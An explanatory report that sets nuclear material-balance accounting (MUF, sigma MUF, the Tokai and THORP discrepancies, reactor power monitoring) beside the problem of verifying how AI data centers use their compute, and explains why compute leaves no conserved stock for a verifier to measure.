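# Accounting for AI compute without a conservation law: what could replace "material unaccounted for"

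## How does a nuclear material balance work, and how is AI compute measured?

Nuclear material accountancy is a method of checking that uranium and plutonium in civil use have not gone missing. Plant operators measure the material they hold and the material that moves in and out, and they report the figures to their government. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which verifies that states do not turn civil nuclear material into weapons, receives those reports and sends inspectors to check them. The amount at the start, plus what came in, minus what went out, should equal the amount at the end. Inspectors call any difference "material unaccounted for", or MUF.

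AI development depends on computing power, or compute, which companies get by running large numbers of specialized chips in data centers. If governments or companies agreed to limit or disclose some uses of compute, one party (the prover) would have to show that it was complying, and another (the verifier) would have to check. The verifier would want to know whether a data center had done work its owner did not declare. But compute is a rate, and using it leaves nothing behind to weigh, so a verifier cannot simply copy the arithmetic of a nuclear material balance.

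### Closing a balance

A balance needs a boundary and two dates. The boundary encloses a material balance area, which is all or part of a plant, drawn so that the operator can measure everything that crosses it and can take stock of everything inside. Most plants form a single area, though according to the IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008) large reprocessing and manufacturing plants frequently need more than one. The two dates are those of successive physical stocktakings, and the time between them is the material balance period. For that area and that period, the IAEA (2022) computes:

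MUF = (opening inventory + increases − decreases) − closing inventory

The part in brackets is the book inventory, the amount that should be present if the records are right. The closing inventory is the amount the operator measures. Suppose an area opens the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg and ships 280 kg. The book inventory is 520 kg. If the operator measures 517 kg, MUF is 3 kg. A negative MUF means that the operator measured more than the book inventory.

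Whether three missing kilograms matter depends on the form of the material. Most reactors and stores of reactor fuel hold it as whole, identifiable objects such as fuel assemblies. In item accounting, the inspector counts these objects, reads their serial numbers and checks that nobody has opened them. The expected material unaccounted for (MUF) is exactly zero. Any other figure indicates a problem that somebody has to investigate, though it may be only a clerical error.

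Other plants handle material in bulk, as liquid, gas, powder, or small pieces that nobody labels individually. These include enrichment plants, fuel factories, and reprocessing plants, which dissolve spent reactor fuel and extract the plutonium. An operator can know the contents of a tank only by measuring volume and concentration, and every such measurement is slightly off. Some material also stays in pipes and filters. Operators estimate most of this "hold-up" from models of the equipment, with larger errors than in ordinary measurements. The IAEA therefore expects a nonzero MUF at a bulk plant even when nobody has taken anything. In its accounting handbook, the IAEA treats MUF as an estimate of how much material might have been available for diversion, the safeguards term for moving declared material to weapons or to unknown purposes. A nonzero MUF is not in itself a sign that diversion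 took place. To tell whether it points to diversion, the inspector must know how much MUF could come from measurement error alone.

### Random error, systematic error and sigma MUF

Safeguards statisticians commonly assume that errors scale with the quantity they measure. Shoman (2024), in *MAPIT User's Guide*, the manual for an accounting toolkit from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, gives the standard model:

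measured value = true value × (1 + r + s)

Here r is the random error and s the systematic error. Both follow normal distributions centered on zero, with relative standard deviations δr and δs. The random error takes a new value at every measurement, while the systematic error keeps one value through a series of measurements, typically until someone recalibrates the instrument. On a scale, for example, a trembling needle causes a large random error, and a wrongly set zero causes a systematic one.

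Only the random part averages out. Suppose an operator measures 100 batches of 10 kg each, and the random and systematic errors both have a standard deviation of 0.3%. The random error on one batch is about 0.03 kg. Some measurements are too high and others too low, so the errors partly cancel, and their sum grows only with the square root of the number of batches, to about 0.3 kg. The systematic error is also about 0.03 kg per batch, but it has the same sign every time, so it adds up to about 3 kg. For the full 1,000 kg, the random error is therefore about 0.03% and the systematic error is still 0.3%. Measuring more batches would reduce only the random percentage.

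Sigma MUF is the standard deviation of MUF that measurement error alone would produce. Sandia National Laboratories' *MUF and SigmaMUF* derives it by adding up the variances (squared standard deviations) of the terms in the balance. An input total I contributes I²(δr² + δs²), and an output total O contributes in the same way. The opening stock C0 and the closing stock C1 need more care, because the operator often measures both with the same instrument at the same calibration. The two readings then share one systematic error, and since the balance takes the difference between the stocks, much of that error cancels. With one measurement point for each term, the result rearranges to:

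sigma MUF² = I²(δr² + δs²) + O²(δr² + δs²) + (C0² + C1²)δr² + (C1 − C0)²δs²

Each measurement point has its own δr and δs, and the terms for all the points in a plant are added together. When an operator measures a flow as n batches of similar size, the random part of that flow's term falls from δr² to δr²/n. If the stock is the same at the start and end of the period, the last term is zero. At a busy plant, most of the remaining error is systematic error on the flows, which grows in direct proportion to the amount of material passing through.

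### The smallest loss an inspector can detect

An inspector tests MUF against a threshold. In *An Overview of Statistical Methods used in Nuclear Safeguards*, Burr, Bonner and colleagues justify the usual assumption that MUF is normally distributed by noting that it sums many separate measurements. If nothing is missing, the distribution centers on zero. A one-sided test for losses with a threshold of 1.65 sigma then produces a false alarm in 5% of balances.

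Now let an amount L be missing. The whole distribution moves up by L and keeps its width. The chance of an alarm becomes Φ(L/sigma − 1.65), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. A loss exactly at the threshold sets off the alarm only half the time. To catch it 95% of the time, the center of the shifted distribution must lie another 1.65 sigma above the threshold:

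smallest detectable loss = (1.65 + 1.65) × sigma MUF ≈ 3.3 × sigma MUF

The factor depends on how many false alarms an inspectorate will accept. The IAEA's glossary gives 1% as an example of a false-alarm rate, which raises the threshold to 2.33 sigma and the smallest detectable loss to about 4 sigma. Burr and colleagues describe alarm thresholds of 2 to 3 sigma as normal practice, and at 3 sigma the smallest detectable loss is about 4.65 sigma. A factor of 3.3 therefore makes small losses look rather easier to detect than they are at these thresholds.

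The IAEA judges the result against the significant quantity, the approximate amount of material with which the making of one nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. This is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. These figures allow for material lost in making a bomb, so they differ from the critical mass.

A reprocessing plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and closes one balance a year with an uncertainty of 1% has a sigma MUF of 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. The smallest loss that the test detects with 95% probability is about 264 kg, enough for 33 bombs by the IAEA's measure. Removing 8 kg over the year would shift the distribution by a tenth of a sigma and raise the chance of an alarm from 5% to about 6%. Detecting 8 kg with 95% probability would require a sigma of 2.4 kg, or 0.03% of the throughput.

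A plant that handled 80 kg a year with the same 1% uncertainty would have a sigma of 0.8 kg and could detect a loss of less than 3 kg. The absolute error grows with the amount of material a plant handles, while the amount needed for a bomb stays fixed, so a bomb's worth of missing material is harder to detect at large bulk plants. According to the Sandia documentation, closing the balance every month does not solve this problem for slow losses.

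Specialists have disagreed about how much this shortfall should count against safeguards. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* revisits an argument by an analyst named Miller that the IAEA's detection goals are reasonable performance criteria for effective safeguards. Miller's reasons were the credibility of the international system and the need for national accounting strict enough to deter theft by groups inside a country. The goal of detecting the loss of one significant quantity has not changed since Miller wrote, although the IAEA no longer applies it everywhere. Inspectors also seal containers and install cameras, which can reveal a removal too small to show up in the balance.

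### Is 1% still the right figure?

The 1% comes from a set of expected uncertainties that the IAEA drew up in the 1970s. They range from 0.2% for uranium enrichment to 25% for waste stores, with 0.5% for plutonium fuel fabrication and 1% for plutonium reprocessing. According to the IAEA's *International Target Values for Measurement Uncertainties in Safeguarding Nuclear Materials* (2022), nobody has revised them since, and they reflect what operators could achieve several decades ago. The document also gives newer figures for individual measurements, most of them derived from more than 30 years of paired readings by operators and inspectors. It sets these figures at a level that an ordinary plant laboratory should reach under normal conditions.

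These newer values allow a rough reconstruction of the 8,000 kg example. Suppose the plutonium enters in solution as 200 batches of 40 kg and leaves as 200 batches of oxide powder. The operator calculates the amount of incoming plutonium from the volume and density of the liquid, measured in a modern, well-calibrated tank, and from laboratory analysis of a sample. To measure the plutonium in the outgoing powder, the operator needs only a scale and an analysis.

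| Measurement | Random error, % | Systematic error, % |
|---|---|---|
| Input: volume in tank | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Input: density | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Input: taking the sample | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Input: plutonium analysis | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| **Input, combined, per batch** | **0.37** | **0.30** |
| Output: weighing | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Output: taking the sample | 0.10 | no value set |
| Output: plutonium analysis | 0.15 | 0.10 |
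| **Output, combined, per batch** | **0.18** | **0.10** |

The combined rows are square roots of sums of squares. Over 200 batches, the random parts fall below 0.03%. If the systematic parts persist all year, the input contributes about 24 kg to sigma MUF and the output about 8 kg, which combine to 26 kg, or 0.32% of throughput. With the values for older tanks and diluted samples, sigma MUF is about 34 kg. Both figures leave out waste, hold-up and the stock inside the process, so sigma MUF at a real plant would be somewhat larger.

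The old 1% figure is two to three times too high for the main flows, but the conclusion still holds. With a sigma of 26 kg, the smallest detectable loss is about 85 kg, more than ten significant quantities, and the chance of noticing a missing 8 kg is about 9%. Frequent recalibration would reduce the instruments' contribution, because each recalibration introduces a new systematic error and these errors partly cancel over the year. It might not reduce the 0.2% error on input sampling, which the IAEA traces to evaporation as compressed air lifts the sample out of the tank. If that bias kept the same sign all year, it would amount to 16 kg by itself.

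### When the operator falsifies the books

The test on MUF uses the operator's own figures, and the operator may be the one taking the material. The IAEA distinguishes two ways of hiding a removal. In "diversion into MUF", the operator keeps honest records, so the loss appears in MUF, and the operator counts on sigma MUF being large enough to hide it. In "diversion into D", the operator leaves the records as they were, so they still include the missing material and MUF stays near zero.

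Only a second set of measurements can expose false records. The inspector picks a random sample of n items from a group of N, measures them independently, and scales up the differences:

D = (N/n) × sum of (operator's value − inspector's value)

The number of items an inspector must check depends on how the operator might spread the theft. Suppose the operator wants to steal 8 kg of plutonium from 200 cans that hold 2 kg each. One way is to empty four cans. The IAEA's formula for the sample size is n = N(1 − β^(1/d)), where N is the total number of items, β is the acceptable chance of missing every falsified item and d is the number of falsified items. For a 90% chance of picking at least one empty can, the inspector must check 88 of the 200. But the operator could instead take 2% from every can. Any can in the sample would then be falsified, but the inspector's measurements would have to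 be precise enough to detect a 2% shortfall. Inspectors therefore combine quick checks on many items with precise laboratory analysis of a few.

MUF − D is the inspector's own estimate of MUF. D is the sum of the differences for each term, with each difference taking the sign that its term has in the MUF formula. If the operator removes 20 kg from the area with a book inventory of 520 kg but still reports 520 kg, MUF is zero. The inspector finds 500 kg, and because the closing inventory enters the formula with a minus sign, D is −20 kg and MUF − D is 20 kg. If the operator had admitted half the loss by reporting 510 kg, MUF would be 10 kg, D would be −10 kg, and MUF − D would still be 20 kg. Splitting a theft between MUF and D therefore does not help the operator evade this test, provided the inspector has measured most of the important groups of material. For a group that the inspector has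 not measured, the calculation uses the operator's figure, so a false entry there goes undetected.

The protection is also weaker than a simple calculation would suggest. *Notes on the MUF-D statistic*, a conference paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, warns that falsification itself widens the spread of D, because the result depends on which items the inspector happens to pick. Suppose the inspector checks only 20 of the 200 cans, four of which are empty. About 65% of the time, the sample contains no empty can and D is close to zero. If it contains one, scaling up from the sample to all 200 cans turns the missing 2 kg into an apparent 20 kg. D is then far from normally distributed, and detection probabilities that assume the same spread as for honest data can be far too high.

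Burr and colleagues also point out that the alarm threshold for individual operator-inspector differences is hard to set, because inspectors have to estimate the spread of these differences from past inspections, often from few readings. With ten pairs from each of three earlier inspections, and random and systematic errors of equal size, a threshold of 1.65 estimated standard deviations has only a 0.38 probability of keeping the false-alarm rate at or below 5%. To be 99% sure of keeping it there, the inspector has to raise the threshold to 2.94 and will miss more real discrepancies as a result.

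### The units of AI compute

An AI chip is a processor designed to do many multiplications and additions in parallel. One such operation on numbers with a fractional part is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP. The amount of work a chip does is counted in FLOP, and its speed is measured in FLOP per second, written FLOP/s. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, rates its 2022 H100 at a peak of about 10^15 FLOP/s for the 16-bit numbers common in AI training, and its later B200 at a little over twice that. Peak rates are higher when the chip works with shorter, less precise numbers.

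A chip-hour is one chip available for one hour, whether or not anybody uses it. An H100 running at its peak rate would perform 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour.

Chips in AI data centers do two main kinds of work, training and inference. Training creates a model by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, over a large body of data. For a language model that uses all its parameters on every token (a word or part of a word), training takes roughly 6 FLOP per parameter per token. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024 with 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the training took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Inference is the use of a finished model to produce output. It takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, or some 8 × 10^11 FLOP for each token the Llama model reads or writes.

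No chip sustains its peak rate on real work, because it spends part of its time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Model FLOP utilization (MFU) is the number of operations a job mathematically requires divided by the number the chips could have performed at peak in the same time. Meta reached an MFU of 38% to 43% on up to 16,384 H100s. MFU counts an operation only once even if the chips repeat it, so they may have done more arithmetic than the figure implies.

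These units can be illustrated with an invented data center, called the model site. It has 100,000 chips rated at 10^15 FLOP/s each, and a verifier observes it for 90 days. Over that period, the site has 216 million chip-hours available and could perform at most 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP. Its owner declares 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP of work, with every chip kept busy at 40% MFU. At that pace, the site could repeat the Llama training run in about 11 days.

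The gap between the ceiling and the declaration is 4.7 × 10^26 FLOP, or 60% of the site's capacity. At the reprocessing plant, even 1% of the throughput was ten times too coarse. But the gap at the model site differs in kind from MUF, because if the owner is honest, it consists of operations that nobody performed.

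## Why does the nuclear balance close, and why does a compute balance not?

A nuclear material balance closes because a chemical plant can neither create nor destroy plutonium. Workers can cut up a fuel rod, dissolve it in acid and turn the product into powder, and the amount of plutonium stays the same, apart from a small, calculable loss to radioactive decay. Inspectors rely on this conservation in several ways, very few of which have a substitute in compute accounting.

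### What conservation does for the inspector

An inspector can predict the result of a nuclear material balance before seeing any data and without modeling the plant's chemistry. Whatever happens to the material between two stocktakings, the book inventory and the closing inventory should agree, so the difference between them, called material unaccounted for (MUF), should be zero. In its safeguards manual, the IAEA (1982) separates the observed MUF, which comes from imperfect measurements, from the true MUF, which perfect measurements would give. The true MUF consists of unmeasured stock, process losses, recording mistakes and any diverted material. Measurement error scatters the observed figure around the true one, so the expected discrepancy is zero if a plant has none of those four problems.

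The inspector can test this prediction because operators measure the opening stock, receipts, shipments and closing stock separately, and any three of these figures are enough to calculate the fourth.

The balance also indicates the size and direction of a discrepancy. If a thief takes 3 kg, the expected MUF rises by 3 kg, whether the theft happens in one night from a tank or over six months from a shelf. An unrecorded delivery of 3 kg lowers it by the same amount. MUF does not identify where the discrepancy occurred or what caused it.

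Conservation also ties each period to the next, because the closing stock of one period is the opening stock of the following one. Suppose an operator takes 10 kg from an area that should hold 520 kg and reports 520 kg anyway. The next period opens with 520 kg on paper and 510 kg in the plant. If receipts and shipments are equal that year, the operator must overstate the closing stock by 10 kg again, and every year after that. The false entry can be discovered whenever somebody measures the real stock, or when the plant shuts down and empties its tanks.

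Missing plutonium still exists somewhere, which is the most useful fact for an investigation. If it is in a pipe or a waste tank, people can measure it, even decades after the accounts went wrong.

### Plutonium in the waste tanks at Tokai

In January 2003, the Japanese government reported that its reprocessing plant at Tokai had recovered 206 kg less plutonium than expected since it opened in 1977. That is more than 25 significant quantities. The plant had processed 1,003 metric tons of spent fuel and extracted 6.9 tons of plutonium, according to The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003).

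The 206 kg was a shipper-receiver difference, which is related to MUF but compares figures from two sites. Reactor operators had used computer codes to estimate how much plutonium their spent fuel contained. The reprocessing plant dissolved the fuel and measured the plutonium that reached its input tank. A working group of the government, the IAEA and the plant's operator looked for the reasons why the second figure was lower. Japan's science ministry, MEXT, published the outcome on April 1, 2003, in MEXT's *核燃料サイクル開発機構 東海再処理施設における計量管理の改善状況* (2003), a report on improvements to the plant's accounting:

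| Part of the 206 kg | Amount | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| In highly radioactive liquid waste | 106 kg | Residue washed off filters had bypassed the input tank |
| Stuck to metal fuel cladding | 12 kg | A new neutron detector measured it on discarded cladding |
| Radioactive decay | 29 kg | The accounts had left out decay before 1994 |
| Still unexplained | 59 kg | MEXT attributed it to errors in calculation and measurement |

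The liquid waste accounted for more than half of the gap. Filters had caught spent fuel that did not dissolve. When workers washed the filters, the liquid bypassed the input tank and ran to the waste tanks, so nobody counted the plutonium in it. According to UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms*, the IAEA and Japan agreed in 1996 to take random samples from the waste tanks. With better analysis of the waste, the working group found about 94 kg of plutonium still in the tanks and another 17 kg that had gone to the facility that turns waste into glass. It then subtracted about 4 kg that had passed through the input tank in the normal way.

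Some of this plutonium had bypassed the measuring point many years before anyone looked for it. Because it was still in the waste, nobody had to reconstruct what the plant did on a particular day in the 1980s to find it.

The remaining 59 kg was about 0.9% of the plutonium processed, but amounted to seven significant quantities. MEXT considered it reasonable given the errors in the measurements and calculations, and the IAEA confirmed the revised figures. Part of the 59 kg may never have existed, because the shippers' figures came from a model of what happens inside a reactor, and the model could have overestimated the plutonium. Conservation guarantees that two correct measurements of the same material agree, but not that a measurement agrees with an estimate.

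A nearby plutonium fuel plant in the Tokai complex had a simpler version of the problem. In May 1994, Japanese officials admitted that 70 kg of plutonium missing from the plant's accounts had collected as dust in 17 glove boxes, the sealed cabinets where workers handle it. WISE's *PU no longer unaccounted for?* (1994), from an anti-nuclear group, quotes a spokesman for the operator who had never expected so much to stick there. Such material can return to the accounts later. Japan's national figures for 2004 include an increase of 11.8 kg under the heading of material unaccounted for, and CNIC's *Japan’s Separated Plutonium Inventory (as at 2004)* attributes most of it to material that had stuck to instruments in glove boxes over time.

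### Twenty tons of uranium on the floor at THORP

At THORP, a reprocessing plant at Sellafield in northern England, accountants noticed a large loss that the plant's leak detection had missed. The leak came from a pipe that carried dissolved fuel into a tank where operators weighed it for the accounts. The pipe may have started to crack in July 2004, and the leak worsened sharply on January 15, 2005. The liquid collected on the floor of a sealed concrete cell that nobody could enter.

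Nuclear Engineering International reconstructs the discovery from the operator's inquiry. The depth gauge in the cell was stuck. A sample taken from the floor drain in August 2004 contained 50 grams of uranium per liter, but the result did not reach the people who could have acted on it. Accountants were also comparing the material that entered the plant in spent fuel with the material the plant recovered. The difference was normally within 0.45% either way. For fuel processed in the summer of 2004 it was 0.59%, but nobody was alarmed. On March 17, 2005, the accountants found a difference of 3% for the next lot. Managers suspected an error in a complicated calculation, and the plant kept running. In mid-April, two more results showed differences of 3.9% and 9%.

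On April 18, the accountants calculated that about 85 cubic meters of liquid, containing about 19 tons of uranium, had gone missing. Two days later, a camera inspection found the liquid. According to World Nuclear News' *Thorp report calls for sustained excellence*, the British safety regulator put the leak at 83 cubic meters, containing 22 tons of uranium and about 160 kg of plutonium. The accountants had therefore estimated the volume to within a few percent without knowing that a pipe had broken. Staff later pumped all the material back into the plant.

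The accounting was slow, though, and the leak had gone on for at least eight months. Livens and Bodel point out in *Towards a simpler and safer nuclear sector* that the accounts were intended to meet non-proliferation commitments, not to monitor the plant. The figures could take more than a month to produce after a batch of fuel was finished. The leak was also large, at 20 significant quantities of plutonium, and a much smaller loss could have stayed within the normal range of differences.

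### Capacity is a total with no closing stock

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe compute accounting as a comparison between sources of compute and uses of compute. They consider compute easier to account for than the data, algorithms or skilled staff that AI development also needs, because it depends on specialized chips in large, power-hungry buildings. For the sources, this is a fair point. A verifier who knows how many chips a site has and how fast they are can calculate its capacity over any period:

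capacity = sum over all chips of (rated speed × time available)

For the model site, this comes to the 216 million chip-hours, or 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP at peak speed, given earlier.

The uses of this capacity also add up to a known total:

available = declared use + undeclared use + idle + overhead

Idle capacity is the capacity of chips that have no work. Overhead is the capacity that busy chips lose while they wait for data, repeat calculations or restart after a failure. Every operation the chips could have performed falls under one of these four headings, so the equation is true by definition. It would hold equally well at an honest site and at one that spent a month on a secret training run.

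A verifier can know the total number of chip-hours more precisely than a nuclear operator knows the contents of a tank, because a chip provides exactly 24 a day and no operator can create or destroy one. But the nuclear balance also needs a closing stock, and chip-hours don't leave one. Plutonium that nobody used this year is still in the tank at the end of the year, where an inspector can weigh it, whereas an unused chip-hour is gone when the hour is over. To know how many chip-hours went unused, the verifier needs evidence collected during the year.

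A compute balance therefore has too few measurements, whereas the nuclear balance has one more than it needs. The verifier can calculate the available capacity and may be able to verify the declared work, but undeclared use, idle capacity and overhead remain as three unknowns in a single equation. The balance for one quarter also does not constrain the next, because unused chip-hours cannot be carried forward, so an owner who overstates idle time in one quarter does not have to do so again in the next.

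The equation does let the verifier detect when an owner declares more compute than the reported chips could perform. If the owner of the model site declared 9 × 10^26 FLOP for the 90 days, the verifier would know that either this figure was wrong or the site had more or faster chips than the owner had admitted. But an owner with something to hide would usually want to declare too little compute, and a limit based on capacity does not prevent that.

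### Accounting by difference

A nuclear material balance also can't be used to detect missing material if the operator calculates one of its terms from the others instead of measuring it. Suppose 100 kg of plutonium enters a process step and 97 kg leaves as product. The operator hasn't measured the waste, so it subtracts 97 from 100 and records 3 kg of waste. Material unaccounted for (MUF) is then 100 − 97 − 3 = 0 kg. If the waste really contained 1 kg and someone took the other 2 kg, the operator would still record 3 kg of waste, and MUF would still be zero. If the operator had measured the waste, MUF would have been 2 kg.

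The IAEA manual also uses a waste stream as its example, and states that the "use of by-difference accounting results in a meaningless MUF." This is because the definition of MUF assumes that the operator has measured every term of the balance.

A data center owner who calculates idle time and overhead by subtraction is doing the same thing. The owner of the model site attributes the whole gap of 4.7 × 10^26 FLOP between capacity and declared work to overhead. Suppose the verifier has confirmed the declared work, but the owner may also have trained a secret model. Training with 10^25 FLOP at 40% MFU takes 10^25 ÷ (0.4 × 3.6 × 10^18), or 6.9 million chip-hours. This is 3.2% of the site's total, equivalent to about 3,200 chips running for the whole period or the entire site running for just under three days. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes 69 million chip-hours, or 32% of the total. The European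 Union's AI Act sets a threshold for extra obligations at 10^25 FLOP, and California's SB 53 sets one at 10^26.

| At the model site over 90 days | Nothing hidden | 10^25 FLOP hidden | 10^26 FLOP hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak capacity, 10^26 FLOP | 7.8 | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| Declared work, 10^26 FLOP | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Hidden work, 10^26 FLOP | 0 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| True idle capacity and overhead, 10^26 FLOP | 4.7 | 4.6 | 3.7 |
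| Idle capacity and overhead by subtraction, 10^26 FLOP | 4.7 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| True MFU of the declared work | 40% | 41.3% | 59% |
| Chips present on day 91 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |

The subtraction gives the same overhead in all three cases, so the balance closes each time. The cases differ in how efficiently the site did its declared work. To make room for the secret run, the owner must finish the declared work in fewer chip-hours than it reports. For the smaller secret run, an MFU of 41.3% instead of 40% is enough, and both values are within the range Meta reported for training Llama 3.1.

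The same mistake can also slip in through the choice of MFU. One of the methods that Baker and colleagues outline converts declared work into chip-hours:

chip-hours explained = declared model FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per chip-hour × MFU)

A verifier cannot test a declaration using an MFU calculated from the site's own totals, because every declaration would pass. If the verifier calculated the MFU by dividing the declared work by the site's peak capacity, the formula would return exactly 216 million chip-hours for the model site, or 100% of those available. If the owner had declared half as much work, the calculated MFU would fall to 20%, and the formula would still return 216 million.

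Baker and colleagues avoid this by having the verifier independently make a deliberately high estimate of how efficient the work could have been. They note that developers already commonly reach about 50% MFU in training. At 50% MFU, the declared work at the model site accounts for only 173 million chip-hours. The other 43 million, or 20% of the total, remain unexplained even if the owner has hidden nothing and runs its chips less efficiently than the verifier assumed. That is about six times what the smaller secret run would need.

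The independent estimate makes the balance a real test, because the owner can now fail it. But the expected result for an honest owner is no longer zero. It depends on the chips, the type of work and the skill of the engineers, so the verifier has to know something about all three. Baker and colleagues recognize that honest owners could fail to account for all their capacity, and suggest that the verifier use a realistic estimate and perhaps help owners reach it. The accountants at THORP didn't need this kind of knowledge, because a kilogram of uranium that entered the plant should have come out whether the plant ran well or badly.

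The alternative is to measure idle time and overhead directly, as the nuclear operator should have measured the waste. The remainder would then be a real discrepancy with its own measurement error, and a verifier could build a statistic on it. The statistic's usefulness would depend on how well anyone can measure idle time.

### What remains on day 91

Suppose the verifier has not watched the model site and counts its chips the day after the 90 days end. The site started with 100,000 chips, none arrived or left, and the verifier counts 100,000. The item accounts balance, but they would also balance if the owner had just finished training a secret model with 10^26 FLOP. At a plutonium plant, the equivalent act, diverting plutonium, would have left the stock short.

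A training run produces a file of model weights, the parameter values that the model has learned. If inspectors found weights that no declared run could explain, they would have strong evidence of a secret run, but they could not tell from the file's size how much computing had gone into it. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, stored at two bytes per parameter, fills about 810 gigabytes. The file would have been the same size if Meta had stopped training after a quarter of the tokens.

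An owner can also easily remove a file of model weights. Baker and colleagues cite a price of $90 for a two-terabyte drive, which would hold two copies. Copying the weights leaves the original intact, and deleting them creates no shortfall elsewhere, so the number of files on a site is not conserved. Inference does not produce new weights, and its outputs may go to users and leave the data center within seconds.

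Logs are closer to an account of what happened. Software in a data center routinely records which jobs started, how long they ran and which chips failed. These records share the weakness of a nuclear operator's books, because the party under inspection writes them. If a plutonium operator alters the books, the contents of the tanks may still contradict them, but a data center owner who deletes the entries for a secret job only has to keep the remaining logs consistent with one another. Careless deletion might well leave contradictions, and owners and verifiers could agree in advance on records that are harder to forge, but someone would have to create those records while the chips were running. A verifier who decided in 2027 to investigate a run from 2025 could not create them afterwards, whereas the working group at Tokai could still sample old waste.

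Chips also age with use, especially at high temperatures and power levels. Of the traces that computing leaves, wear is the nearest to a physical stock that use draws down. But chips do not start with a known and equal amount of life, and the rate of aging depends on cooling, workload and small differences in manufacture. Baker and colleagues mention wear only as one of several factors that a verifier might need to work out a chip's energy efficiency. The signal would also be tiny. A secret run of 10^25 FLOP, spread evenly over the model site, adds less than three days of work to each chip, and hardly any wear if the chips would otherwise have been busy with declared jobs. Declared and undeclared work age a chip in the same way, so even a perfect measurement of wear would give only their combined total.

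## How do nuclear safeguards handle quantities that are not conserved?

Nuclear inspectors also have to account for quantities that no conservation law covers. Reactors create plutonium and use up uranium, so the amounts that go in and come out differ even when nobody steals anything. Enrichment plants, which raise the share of the isotope uranium-235 in uranium, can do a limited amount of work each year. Unused capacity, like unused chip-hours, cannot be saved for later. The IAEA has safeguarded both kinds of facility for decades.

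### Calculating the plutonium a reactor makes

In a reactor, uranium-235 nuclei split and release neutrons. Nuclei of uranium-238, the far more common isotope, absorb some of these neutrons and turn into plutonium within days. The material balance therefore needs two more terms. The IAEA counts the new plutonium as an increase, called "nuclear production". It counts the uranium a reactor burns and the material lost to radioactive decay as a decrease, called "nuclear loss". Plutonium-241, for example, has a half-life of about 14 years, so a store loses 38% of it in a decade.

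book inventory = opening stock + receipts + nuclear production − shipments − nuclear loss

Nobody can weigh the plutonium inside an intensely radioactive fuel assembly, so the operator calculates production and loss from the reactor's power history. Every fission releases nearly the same amount of heat. Splitting about one gram of uranium yields one megawatt-day, which is the heat from one megawatt sustained for a day. From the total heat, engineers can work out the number of fissions and the number of neutrons released, and then use a model of the reactor to estimate how many neutrons the uranium-238 captured. The result is a conversion factor:

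plutonium made = thermal power × days at power × grams per megawatt-day

A 40-megawatt reactor that burns natural uranium and runs 80% of the time produces 11,680 megawatt-days of heat a year. By a rule of thumb of 0.9 grams of plutonium per megawatt-day, it makes 10.5 kg of plutonium a year, somewhat more than the significant quantity of 8 kg. The Iran Primer's *Iran Fact File* gives a similar estimate, about 10 kg a year, for the 40-megawatt reactor that Iran was building near Arak.

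The conversion factor is not a constant, though, and 0.9 looks high for this reactor. Kemp (2015), in *Two Methods for Converting a Heavy-Water Research Reactor to Use Low-Enriched-Uranium Fuel*, simulated the Arak fuel. The results imply the following range:

| Fuel | Grams per megawatt-day | Plutonium from 11,680 megawatt-days |
|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium, rule of thumb | 0.9 | 10.5 kg |
| Natural uranium, nearly fresh | 0.78 | 9.1 kg |
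| Natural uranium, removed while the plutonium is weapon-grade | 0.67 | 7.8 kg |
| Natural uranium, after 10 megawatt-days per kg | 0.43 | 5.0 kg |
| Uranium enriched to 5%, modified core, weapon-grade plutonium | 0.13 | 1.5 kg |

The amount of plutonium per unit of heat falls as fuel stays in the reactor, because the reactor burns some of the plutonium it has made. It is much lower for enriched fuel, which contains less uranium-238 to capture neutrons. The same amount of heat can therefore correspond to 1.5 kg of plutonium or to 9 kg. To convert heat to plutonium with any confidence, an inspector has to know what fuel the reactor used and how long the fuel stayed in the reactor.

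The reactor's material balance can't test the plutonium calculation, because the operator uses the same calculated figure for the book inventory and for the closing stock. The two agree even if the figure is wrong. The calculation can't be tested independently until a reprocessing plant measures the dissolved fuel, as at Tokai.

### Monitoring a reactor's power

A reactor operator could also make undeclared plutonium by placing pieces of uranium, called targets, in or near the core and removing them before an inspection. The reactor's power limits how much plutonium this can yield. *Safeguards at research reactors* (Zuccaro-Labellarte and Fagerholm) cites studies showing that a research reactor below about 25 megawatts cannot make a significant quantity in a year. The rule of thumb gives nearly the same limit, since 25 megawatts for 365 days yields 8.2 kg of plutonium. The IAEA evaluates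 every research reactor above 25 megawatts for its ability to make a significant quantity in a year. In 1996, this applied to about ten reactors.

The limit only holds if the reactor runs at the power its operator declares. At some research reactors, the IAEA has installed unattended monitors that measure the flow and temperature of the cooling water:

thermal power = coolant flow × heat capacity × temperature rise

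The Arak reactor's designers planned for cooling water to enter at 50°C and leave at 70°C, which requires a flow of about 480 kg per second at 40 megawatts. If the operator raised the power to 50 megawatts without changing the flow, the water would leave at 75°C. Inspectors can also place neutron detectors outside the reactor's shielding.

An operator could make plutonium at a reactor's declared power by replacing targets for medical isotopes with uranium targets. A power monitor would not detect the switch because it does not measure where the neutrons go. In *A Win-Win Solution for Iran's Arak Reactor*, Ahmad, von Hippel and colleagues calculate that a 20-megawatt reactor with fuel enriched to just under 20% would make only 0.7 kg of plutonium a year, but note that the IAEA would still have to watch for natural-uranium targets.

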